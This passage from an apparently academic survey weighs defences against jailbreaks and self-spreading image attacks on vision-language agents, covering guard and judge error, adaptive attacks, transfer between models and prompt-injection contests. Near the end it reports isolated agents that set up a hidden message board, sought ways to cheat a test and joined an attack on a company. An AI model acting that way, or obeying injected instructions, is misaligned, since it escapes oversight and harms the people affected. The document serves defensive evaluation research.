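However, the guards and judges were closely related models. In the runs above, one guard was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and one judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another set of runs, Mistral 7B was both guard and judge, and the success rate on GPT-4o was zero. If a guard blocks everything the judge would flag, the defence gets a perfect score even when both miss the same harmful answers. Das and colleagues checked 65 defended answers per model by hand, and their success rates matched the judges'. That is reassuring, but the samples contained only one harmful answer from LLaVA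 and four from GPT-4o.

Das and colleagues tested harmless use with a single picture and question in ChatGPT, which FragGuard did not block. One example is too few to show how often FragGuard blocks harmless answers. Because it takes the highest score, any guard can block an answer by flagging one piece. An answer in ten pieces goes through 30 checks. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors were independent, FragGuard would block 26% of such harmless answers. It would also need 30 extra model calls per answer, and Das and colleagues give no cost figures.

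The choice of requests may also favour strict guards. MM-SafetyBench includes requests for legal, financial and health advice. Ren and colleagues left professional advice out of their sample because current VLMs usually handle it safely without refusing. In Das and colleagues' test, refusing all requests for such advice does not lower a guard's score.

### AutoDefense under more attacks

In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) counted the harmless answers that a guard blocked, but only for text. They re-tested AutoDefense, in which language-model agents read a model's answer and decide whether the user may see it. In the single-agent version, one agent decides directly. In the two-agent version, an analyser first infers the intention behind the answer and the request that probably led to it, and then a judge decides.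 The three-agent version splits the analyser's two tasks between separate agents.

The AutoDefense paper reported that the defence cut attack success on GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%, but it tested only one attack. Wit and Pang added two more, BetterDan and JB, and collected 390 answers from GPT-3.5 for each attack. GPT-3.5 also served as the guards, and GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers that the guard let through, followed by the share of harmless answers that it blocked.

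| Attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6% / 13.5% | 18.9% / 3.5% | 21.6% / 1.0% |
| BetterDan | 4.3% / 73.0% | 25.0% / 9.5% | 26.7% / 1.1% |
| JB | 2.8% / 62.9% | 38.1% / 22.9% | 64.7% / 10.9% |

In Wit and Pang's tests, adding agents made the guard more lenient. The single agent was the most resistant to jailbreaks, but it blocked up to 73% of harmless answers. Wit and Pang nevertheless conclude that multi-agent systems improve resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives. This is easy to misread because they treat harmless answers as the positive class. Their "false negative" is a harmless answer that the guard blocked, and their "false positive" is a harmful one that it let through.

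JB did best against the larger teams because it produces a refusal followed by a second answer that complies. In some cases, the guards let the whole reply through because it opened with a refusal. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the work may also make the agents lose track of the work as a whole.

Even these figures are weak evidence of how the guards would affect ordinary users. All the answers in the test were replies to jailbreak prompts, so the harmless ones include refusals, and a user loses nothing when a guard blocks a refusal. The guards also added about two seconds to each interaction.

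### Deciding whether an attack worked

Besides human raters, keyword rules and language-model judges, Mao and colleagues list the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API and methods that researchers design for a particular study. Gu and colleagues' exact matching is one of these study-specific methods. It almost never counts a failure as a success, but it tends to undercount successes, and it works only if the attacker wants one particular text. It can't score responses to a request for dangerous instructions, because many different responses would be harmful.

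Keyword rules tend to err in the other direction. They count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so gibberish passes for a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small open models in three ways. One attack translates requests into languages that the models handle poorly. Its success rate was 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language-model judge that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first under the first two methods and last under the third.

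The answers explain much of this. Of the 50 Vicuna answers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. The trained classifier didn't always count more successes than the language-model judge, though. For an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the judge put the success rate at 37.3%. Without independent labels, the researchers couldn't tell which of the two was right.

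Toxicity scores don't measure whether a jailbreak succeeded. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can be abusive without fulfilling the request, and that dangerous instructions can be polite.

### How often judges are wrong

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of English text answers. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 answers in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. It counted 5.8% of failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes. The developers of JADES built the first set, which might have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the second, which came from the developers of a rival judge.

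A poor judge can still have high accuracy when few answers are successful jailbreaks. On the second set, the judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it labelled as successful jailbreaks were correctly labelled. Only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates. The benchmark is also limited to text and covers eight open models, including much newer ones than those in the three studies of defences. Its judge, which combines several language models, passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. This was the best balance among the combinations tried. The human labels are also open to doubt, because a single person labelled 819 of the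 answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe.

Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe answers as unsafe, even models that gave only safe answers would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, but Maple and colleagues report 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The answers with human labels came from jailbreak attempts and were probably much harder to judge than the benchmark's average answer, since the benchmark may include many plain refusals. The judge's error rate therefore depends on the mix of answers, and a defence changes that mix.

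The judge and the guards sometimes apply different definitions of harm. In Wit and Pang's study, the judge, GPT-4.1, labelled a list of programming languages used to write malware as harmful, while the guards classified it as educational. GPT-4.1 also labelled a list of pornography sites as harmless, but the guards blocked it. Some of the guards' recorded errors may therefore be labelling errors.

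Pictures also make answers harder to score. An answer that says to mix the two bottles in a picture may be harmless or lethal depending on what they contain, and a judge that reads only the text can't tell which.

### When judge error changes the ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error. Let $a$ be the true attack success rate, $R$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and $F$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one answer per request, the expected measured rate is

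$$m = Ra + F(1-a).$$

Suppose one hypothetical defence rewrites suspicious answers into safer ones, and another replaces them with a fixed refusal. The judge often misclassifies a careful rewrite as compliance, but hardly ever misclassifies the fixed refusal.

| | Rewriting | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success ($a$) | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful answers recognised ($R$) | 85% | 85% |
| Harmless answers flagged ($F$) | 20% | 1% |
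| Measured attack success ($m$) | 26.5% | 17.8% |

Blocking would score better on the benchmark, although it lets through twice as much harm. Using the same judge for both defences doesn't prevent this, because the judge makes different errors on different kinds of answer. Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent it either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have an unsafe rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet their expected scores are 46% and 60%.

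If $R$ and $F$ are the same for both defences, the ranking stays the same but the gap is multiplied by $R-F$. With Maple and colleagues' error rates, a true difference of ten points would appear as 4.6 points.

Researchers can correct the measured rate if people label a sample of answers from each defended system. Rearranging the formula gives

$$a = \frac{m-F}{R-F}.$$

The sample has to be fairly large. If people had labelled only 100 harmless answers from the rewriting defence, the uncertainty in $F$ alone would give the corrected 10% a margin of error of about ±11 points. With 1,000, the margin would be about ±3.4 points.

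### From one model to a group

A single-model benchmark measures how often one contact with an attack produces a harmful answer. It doesn't measure how an attack image spreads, which depends on how often carriers pass it on ($\beta$) and how soon they lose it ($\gamma$). In the standard test system, the answerer stores the image regardless of what it writes. If every agent ran FragGuard, far fewer would show the attacker's text, but the image would keep moving between albums, and the guard would have to keep working for as long as it circulated.

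If a guard also deleted the picture whenever it objected, $\beta$ would equal the attack success rate. With albums of ten pictures, $\gamma$ is about 0.05, and the outbreak dies out only if $\beta$ is at most 0.1. The table applies this to some of the measured rates. None of these attacks was infectious, so the results only illustrate the size of the effect.

| Defence and model | Attack success | Carriers in the long run |
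|---|---|---|
| Shield and Reflector, LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 53% | 85% → 81% |
| AutoDefense with three agents against JB, GPT-3.5 | 55% → 36% | 82% → 72% |
| Guards reading whole answers, GPT-4o | 77% → 13.5% | 87% → 26% |
| FragGuard, GPT-4o | 77% → 8.1% | 87% → 0% |

A 15-point gain on LLaVA-1.5 barely changes the outcome, but the five-point difference between reading whole answers and reading pieces would end the outbreak, because it moves $\beta$ across the threshold. A benchmark that reports only the reduction in attack success therefore overstates the importance of the first gain and understates that of the second.

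Agents also meet the same image repeatedly. If a guard failed independently in 8% of contacts, 81% of agents would give at least one harmful answer within twenty contacts. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a single model. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they sent it 50 plain requests once each. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, or about 42% according to an informal manual check. To predict the cumulative infection rate, researchers would need to report how attack success changes with the number of contacts.

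Guards that read one message at a time can also miss harm that several messages produce together. Suppose FragGuard blocks anything that scores above 3, and three agents each send a message that scores 2. All three messages pass, even if together they amount to instructions that would score 5. Cutting an answer into pieces helps to catch a short harmful passage in a long harmless answer, but not pieces that are dangerous only in combination. AutoDefense has a related weakness, because its analysers try to infer the original request from one answer, which in this case may be only a third of what the attacker wanted.

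A guard could read whole conversations instead, but in a large group even checking single messages can take hours. A population of 128 agents exchanges 8,192 questions and answers in 64 rounds. At two seconds per message, AutoDefense would need about four and a half hours to check them one after another. If it wrongly blocked 1% of them, about 80 harmless messages would never arrive, and agents working on a shared task might be waiting for them.

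## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far come from attacks not designed to beat the defence being tested. A real attacker can read the paper, download the code and try again. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

A defence may stop an old attack because it has fixed the underlying weakness, or only because it blocks something particular to that attack. Suppose a filter rejects every picture with an altered border, because every attack image its developers have seen has one. It would get a perfect score on a collection of those images, but the VLM would be as easy to subvert as before, and an attacker who knew about the filter would leave the border unaltered.

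Even a large number of random tests can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for deliberately. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Lessons from adversarial images

This problem first became clear in research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Developers kept publishing defences that other researchers soon broke. Some of these defences had only hidden the signals that attack software uses to search for harmful alterations, so the software found nothing even though those alterations still existed.

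Carlini and colleagues responded with principles and a checklist. A developer should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer may keep a small secret, such as a random number, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The developer should then try as hard as possible to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

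Adaptive tests became normal, but many were weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around every one, although almost all had passed their developers' adaptive tests. Developers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

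The 2019 checklist is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it before measuring robustness with AutoAttack. This standard set of four attacks became popular partly in response to the checklist. AutoAttack makes results easier to compare, but its settings are fixed, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to a new defence cannot be automated.

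In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

### A second outbreak under Cowpox

Wu and colleagues ran one adaptive test of Cowpox, their spreading cure, on 128 agents, four of them guarded. At round 65 of 128, the attacker, who knew how Cowpox worked and had a copy of the cure, released a second attack image made to outrank the cure in retrieval. The current infection rate rose again, but its second peak was much lower than its first. Wu and colleagues conclude that some agents were also immune to the new image.

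Giving the attacker the cure is realistic, because an attacker who hosts an agent will probably receive a copy as the cure spreads. The cure can't count as a secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, although a guarded agent can at least make a new cure.

The lower peak has several possible explanations. The old cure may have outranked the new image in many albums, as Wu and colleagues suggest. The new image may have been worse at spreading or at controlling the VLM, because it had a stronger competitor to beat. Or the guarded agents may have made a second cure before the new image had spread far. Two extra runs would help to separate these explanations:

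- Releasing the second image into a population that has never had Cowpox would show how contagious it is on its own.
- Releasing it into a cured population after switching off the guarded agents would show how much protection the old cure gives.

The cumulative infection rate is little help here unless the count restarts at round 65. In Wu and colleagues' other runs with Cowpox, most agents had already shown the attacker's output by round 32, so few were left to add to the total.

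The test also covers only one way of attacking Cowpox. The new image competes with the cure but isn't designed to evade the check that triggers the cure. That check already misses some harmful answers. Infected agents all write much the same text, so a guarded agent judges nearly the same sentence each time it encounters the attack. Only the template around the sentence changes, and a fair test would assume that the attacker knows the pool of templates. If the check never flags the attacker's text, no guarded agent makes a cure, and the attack spreads as it would without Cowpox.

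A change in the attacker's text could also affect the old cure, because the cure's high rank depends on the first attack's text being in an agent's history. Wu and colleagues' equations use the same text for the cure and the adaptive attack, so the test provides little evidence about a second attack that makes agents write different text.

### Is a cure always easier to find?

Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure only has to score highly in retrieval, while an attack image also has to make the VLM write the attacker's text. They conclude that a cure exists for any attack image.

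Let $S$ be all the images that either side could make, $A$ the ones in $S$ that jailbreak the VLM, and $R$ the retrieval score. The attacker has to choose from $A$, while the defender supposedly chooses from the whole of $S$. Since $A$ is part of $S$,

$$\max_{x\in S} R(x)\ \ge\ \max_{x\in A} R(x).$$

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't prove that a cure exists, because it would hold even if the highest-scoring image in $S$ were the attack image itself. A cure must not jailbreak the VLM, so the defender has to choose from the images in $S$ outside $A$. Neither side's options then include the other's. If the best attack image scored 0.40 and the best harmless one 0.39, there would be no cure for that attack.

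The claim may still be true in most cases. Harmless images vastly outnumber attack images, and having to control the VLM as well probably lowers the retrieval score an attacker can achieve. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, raising an attack image's score usually also stopped it from jailbreaking the VLM, but an adaptive attacker would look for exceptions. The adaptive test also used cures made from ordinary pictures, which have to remain easy to retrieve by their own captions. That requirement is not part of the argument.

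Even if every attack image has a cure, the defender still has to notice the attack and make the cure in time. An attacker who released a new image after each recovery could therefore cause repeated outbreaks. Testing this would require several releases in one run, but Wu and colleagues tried only one release.

Ma and colleagues claim the opposite, that an attacker can get past a cure just by making images that agents retrieve more readily, but they didn't test this. In Wu and colleagues' run, an image made for that purpose spread, but less than the original.

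### The assumption behind rehearsal

Ma and colleagues did not run an adaptive test of their method, since they designed none of their eight versions of the attack to evade the rehearsal check. Even without attempts at evasion, the share of infected agents that the check caught varied from 88.4% to 100%.

They argue, without testing it, that an attacker who tried to vary infected agents' behaviour would also make the attack less contagious. Their reason is that an infectious image spreads by making agents repeat themselves, which is the behaviour the check detects.

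The conflict is real but may not be strong enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose carriers used the attack image in only half of their conversations. With an album of ten pictures and no defence, the equation for the spread still gives a plateau of 80%. An agent that rehearses two conversations would use the image in both only a quarter of the time. If the check caught all those cases and the agent then deleted the image, the outbreak would shrink by about 4% per round. If it caught only half, because the conversations sometimes differed enough to pass, the outbreak would grow by about 8% per round. So Ma and colleagues may be right, but the margin is small and depends on how similar infected agents' conversations are.

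An adaptive test should therefore challenge the assumption that infected agents behave more uniformly than healthy ones. Researchers could start with existing traces instead of making a new attack, grouping the infected agents by how varied their conversations were and reporting the detection rate for each group. If the rate fell sharply among the most varied agents, the overall detection rate would be a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

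### What a fair test reports

A reader needs to know what the attacker knew, how much computing power they used and how many tries they had. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) separates some of these factors in its tests of a defence against prompt injection for medical question-answering systems. One attacker knows the defence and aims one attack at each of its three steps. Another rewrites its text after each answer, up to five times. The table gives the success rates without and with the defence on 100 medical cases, for a single model and for MDAgents, a multi-agent system.

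| Attacker | Single model | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence (three attacks) | 21–49% → 5–14% | 19–52% → 3–13% |
| Rewrites after each answer (two attacks) | 54–84% → 29–35% | 64–77% → 27–31% |

The defence helped in every case, but the attacker who could try again did much better than the one who aimed at particular steps. Five rewrites is a small number. If the 35% success rate came from six independent attempts with equal chances, at least one of thirty attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower because some cases may resist every attempt, but measuring the difference would require a test with more attempts.

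Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the effort put into an attack and checking whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the first measured success rate was too low. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day shouldn't count as secure in the way that encryption is.

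For infectious attacks, researchers should report how much computing the attacker can use to prepare images and how many releases the attacker can make. An attacker with copies of the open models can prepare and test images privately for as long as their resources allow, but each release into someone else's population may alert the defender. Wu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that made one release, but they don't say how much computing went into the image.

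The report should also give the result of the strongest attack. On the single model in *The Model Knows Better*, the five attacks succeeded 18% of the time on average with the defence in place, but the best one succeeded 35% of the time, and an attacker would use that one. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks works on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 of 100 inputs, the defence fails on 60.

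In tests on a population of agents, researchers should take the worst case only over what the attacker controls. The attacker chooses the image but not which agents meet, so researchers should average each image's results over many random pairings, then report the average for the most damaging image. Taking the worst of twenty runs instead would partly measure bad luck in the pairings.

Finally, the report should identify who ran the attack. Wu and colleagues tested their own defence, as most developers do. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers are often best placed to find weaknesses in their own defences, but Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily convince themselves that it works. An outside team would have less reason to stop after the first failed attack. However, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated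 existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and many attackers will move on if the first attempt fails. But developers who justify a defence this way should measure how much harder it makes a successful attack.

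The simplest way to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack is to plot attack success against the attacker's budget, with and without the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar curve for adversarial images, with the size of the alteration as the budget. For agents, the budget could be computing time, number of attempts or number of live releases. The horizontal gap between the two curves shows how much more budget the attacker needs to reach the same success rate.

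For example, the strongest attack on the single model in *The Model Knows Better* succeeded in 84% of cases without the defence and 35% with it. If the six attempts were again independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 4 attempts per success without the defence and about 14 with it. The extra attempts are a serious obstacle if each failure risks exposure, but they hardly matter if attempts take no effort and nobody is monitoring them.

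Infectious attacks change this calculation because one success can reach many agents. Suppose an attack image costs \$100 to prepare and a defence raises that to \$1,000. In a population of 100 agents, the cost per agent rises from \$1 to \$10. In a population of a million, it rises from a hundredth of a cent to a tenth of a cent, which is too little to deter an attacker. A defence therefore protects a large population better by limiting how many agents each image reaches than by making the image harder to prepare, so the best measure of cost in a live run is the number of harmful outputs per release.

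Ma and colleagues' defence also requires computation, because it makes extra model calls in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. An attacker, by contrast, needs to create an image only once and can release it in many populations.

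## From test systems to deployed agents

An attack image prepared on an open model threatens a product only if it also works on the product's model. Experiments with simulated populations mostly don't test this, because the attacker prepares the image on the same models that the agents run. Researchers have studied transfer between models separately, usually on one VLM at a time and with images that make a model answer harmful requests but don't spread between agents.

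### Transfer of altered images

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make jailbreak images transfer among more than 40 open VLMs and almost always failed. They attacked 30 models one at a time, and every image jailbroke the model they prepared it on. None worked on any other model, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. They then prepared single images against groups of eight models. Those images worked on all eight models in the group and on none outside it.

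Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, the models had the same starting point but some had extra training data. An image prepared on the first model raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. On a later version of the attacked model, with three times as much training, the attack raised the score only from about 30% to about 40%. An image prepared on eight near-copies at once worked almost perfectly on most of the near-copies not used to prepare it. An attacker with one old copy of a product's model might therefore gain little from it, but could do much better with several close relatives of the current model.

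*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) seems to reach the opposite result. It reports a 58.5% success rate over 17 VLMs, eight open and nine commercial. It gives 52.8% for the commercial models alone, although the individual figures average 52.2%.

Much of the difference comes from what each team tested. Schaeffer and colleagues tested an altered image on its own. Yang and colleagues combined an altered image with text aimed at other protections, such as safety training and content filters, and counted the combination as one attack. They also prepared the image with MiniGPT-4's vision encoder and tested it alone on six open models, including MiniGPT-4.

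| Model | No attack | Image alone | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5% | 90% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50% | 77.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15% | 67.5% | 35% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 10% | 17.5% | 57.5% |

So the image alone transferred to several models. The first four models in the table date from 2023, and the image had little effect on Llama 3.2, from 2024. The percentages are consistent with 40 requests per model, so the rise on Llama 3.2 amounts to three extra answers and could be chance. Age can't fully explain the results, because NVLM-D-72B is also from 2024. The two teams also prepared their images with different aims and scored answers differently, and their results don't show which of these differences matters most.

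It is also unclear how well the image alone would work against a commercial product. Yang and colleagues say that one image reached 44.3% across nine unfamiliar models, some of them commercial, but the table they cite gives results for the combined attack. In the same table, an older attack that relies on the image averaged about 12% on the nine commercial models.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared one image on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on other models. On requests from AdvBench, average compliance among five other open VLMs rose from 6% to 52%. On a milder set of requests, average compliance among three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) rose from 20% to 32%. Judging by the percentages, each commercial model probably received about 50 requests,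 which would give the 12-point rise a margin of error of about ten points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The attack also changes the wording of the requests, so the image may account for only part of the rise.

An infectious image would have to do more than any of these. Yang and Cui and their colleagues count any answer that fulfils a harmful request, whereas Gu and colleagues' image had to produce one exact text and also be selected at the retrieval step. Nobody appears to have published a test of an infectious image prepared only on open models in a population of agents that runs a closed model.

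### Why text transfers more easily

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the contrast with image jailbreaks by where each attack acts. In many VLMs, a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called an adapter converts these for the language model. Each VLM learns its own adapter, so the same picture reaches two language models in different forms, while a text prompt reaches both as the same words.

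Their mathematical example has two models that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. The second uses a rotated version of $\phi(x)$. A change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But a change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation.

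If the attacker picks the most damaging $\delta$ for the first model and the rotation is random, the ratio of the second model's shift to the first's averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, the second model's shift is typically about 1.6% of the first's, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction for the attacker.

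In the example, a change to the input transfers perfectly, and an attacker who changes a picture's pixels is changing the input. Gupta and colleagues argue that changes to pictures nevertheless behave like internal changes because the adapters differ so much. Their measurements support this, since no two of the VLMs they compared represented the same pictures similarly after the adapter. But they studied only VLMs with adapters, so the explanation may not cover models that learn text and images together from the start.

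Text attacks on the same family of VLMs gave very different results. Gupta and colleagues prepared text against two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. The attack always worked on some of those models and never worked on others.

Attacks developed on an open model may still work on a product made by fine-tuning that model (training it further on a developer's own data). Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. Attacks on the internal representation of one version consistently worked on other versions, although such attacks had failed between independently trained models. These models were text-only, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images didn't transfer to some near-copies of a model, so a shared origin makes a successful attack more likely but not certain.

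A product can also be partly open, such as one that uses a closed VLM but retrieves pictures with CLIP. An attacker could then prepare an image that spreads reliably without knowing how to make the VLM misbehave. The population would fill with silent carriers while the current infection rate stayed near zero. The image would do little harm at first, but it would already be in place if the operator switched to a VLM on which it worked.

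### Transfer of defences

There is less evidence on whether defences transfer. Ma and colleagues' method and Ren and colleagues' guards both gave uneven results across open VLMs. Das and colleagues' guard worked on both an open model and GPT-4o, but it checks answers and does not act on albums. Neither of the two defences for populations appears to have a published test on a closed VLM.

The defences would also be hard to move to deployed agents, for different reasons. If the retrieval encoder were closed, only the provider could make a Cowpox cure. A customer of a hosted service could run the rehearsal check, but would have to pay for the extra calls and set the alarm thresholds again. A newer VLM might give more varied or more uniform answers than LLaVA-1.5, and either would change a healthy agent's score.

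A filter's performance can change with the requests it receives, even when the filter and the attack stay the same. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an attack on content filters got every request in one collection past Llama Guard 3, but only 5% of those in another. These figures may be unreliable, because the averages in the same table don't match its entries. Still, a gap that large suggests that operators should test a filter on the kind of material their own agents handle.

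### The age of the test models

The gap between the simulations and current products comes mostly from researchers' choice of older models. The lag between open and closed models explains little of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That same month, Ma and colleagues published a defence whose main tests used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. The newest of their other three models, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, date from 2024. Researchers could close most of the gap by downloading a newer open model.

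The single-model studies by Yang and Cui and colleagues use open VLMs from 2025, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiMo-VL-7B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Llama 4 Scout. The first three are close to LLaVA-1.5 in size, so replacing it with one of them wouldn't need much more hardware, although each call takes longer when a model writes out its reasoning. No published test of a defence on the standard system appears to use any of these models.

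Newer models might be harder to attack. When Cui and colleagues tried their image with AdvBench requests, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 93% of them, compared with 36% for Qwen2.5-VL and 30% for GLM-4.1V. LLaVA-1.6 also complied with 80% of the requests in another collection, SafeBench, without any attack, so a high success rate against LLaVA-1.6 shows little about an attack's strength. But Cui and colleagues prepared their image on a different model from the three they tested. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against every model they attacked directly, whether or not its language model had safety training, so an attacker with the weights of a newer VLM might still succeed.

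Newer models could also make some attacks easier, because they read pictures much better and may therefore be more likely to follow commands written in them. In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that commands written into a picture infected no agents. In IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), however, the security company DeepKeep says that instructions inside images affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site.

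DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and IT-Online gives no success rates. Although the attack didn't copy itself, it is a good reason to repeat Gu and colleagues' test on current models. An attacker who only has to write instructions doesn't need model weights, and might not need to worry about whether the attack transfers between models.

### Who talks to whom

In the standard system, software pairs agents at random, and their only task is to chat. Records of large groups of agents communicating for a purpose are rare. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of hacking skills, found a way to exchange messages. They used the messages to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them later joined an attack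 on the AI company Hugging Face.

The record shows that real communication between agents can be very different from random pairing. This case was not an infectious jailbreak, though, because no outside attacker planted an input to subvert the agents, and they communicated through text and files, not attack images.

One agent set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, five days after the first message, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. That is close to the 64 messages each agent sends in one of Ma and colleagues' runs. However, any agent on the board could read the others' posts, whereas a message in the standard system reaches one partner.

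Some agents also had much more influence than others. During its active periods, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR sampled, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. A hub like this makes an outbreak harder to stop. Membership also changed, with new batches of agents arriving over several days and many agents stopping at the same moment.

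METR warns that its data missed a small fraction of the communication, and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse the rest. For this report, the board's existence matters more than the exact counts. Defences that clean agents' albums would not clean a shared store, so an agent that had just deleted an attack image could pick it up again from there. A filter on the approved channels would also have missed the board, because nobody had intended it to carry messages.

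### Shared and different models

The OpenAI agents ran on several models, while the standard population usually runs on one. A mixture of models helps the defender most if the attacker has overlooked some of them. In Gu and colleagues' mixed population, the attacker had not overlooked any.

Agents that never pass an attack image on count as protected, even if they store it. With random pairing and albums of ten pictures, they would again have to make up 90% of the population to end an outbreak. If five models were equally common and the image worked perfectly on one of them, the outbreak would still grow by 5% per round at first, compared with 45% if every agent ran the vulnerable model. Model diversity therefore slows an outbreak considerably, but it takes a lot of diversity to stop one. The important difference is between retrieval encoders, because they determine which picture an agent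 passes on, so ten different VLMs that share one encoder might all be carriers.

### Tools and permissions

The standard agent can only talk, so an infected one does little damage. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes how Google and the security company Forcepoint both scanned public websites for instructions aimed at AI agents. Forcepoint's researchers consider a browser assistant that can only summarise low-risk, in contrast to an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments.

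The largest public test of agents with tools took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 participants competed for \$171,800 in prizes by attacking agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (3.4%) led an agent to break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

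Indirect attacks, which reached the agent through material it read while working, succeeded much more often than attacks the participant typed into the chat. The table gives success rates per session, which are higher than the rates per attempt because a session could include several attempts.

| What the attack achieved | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
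| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

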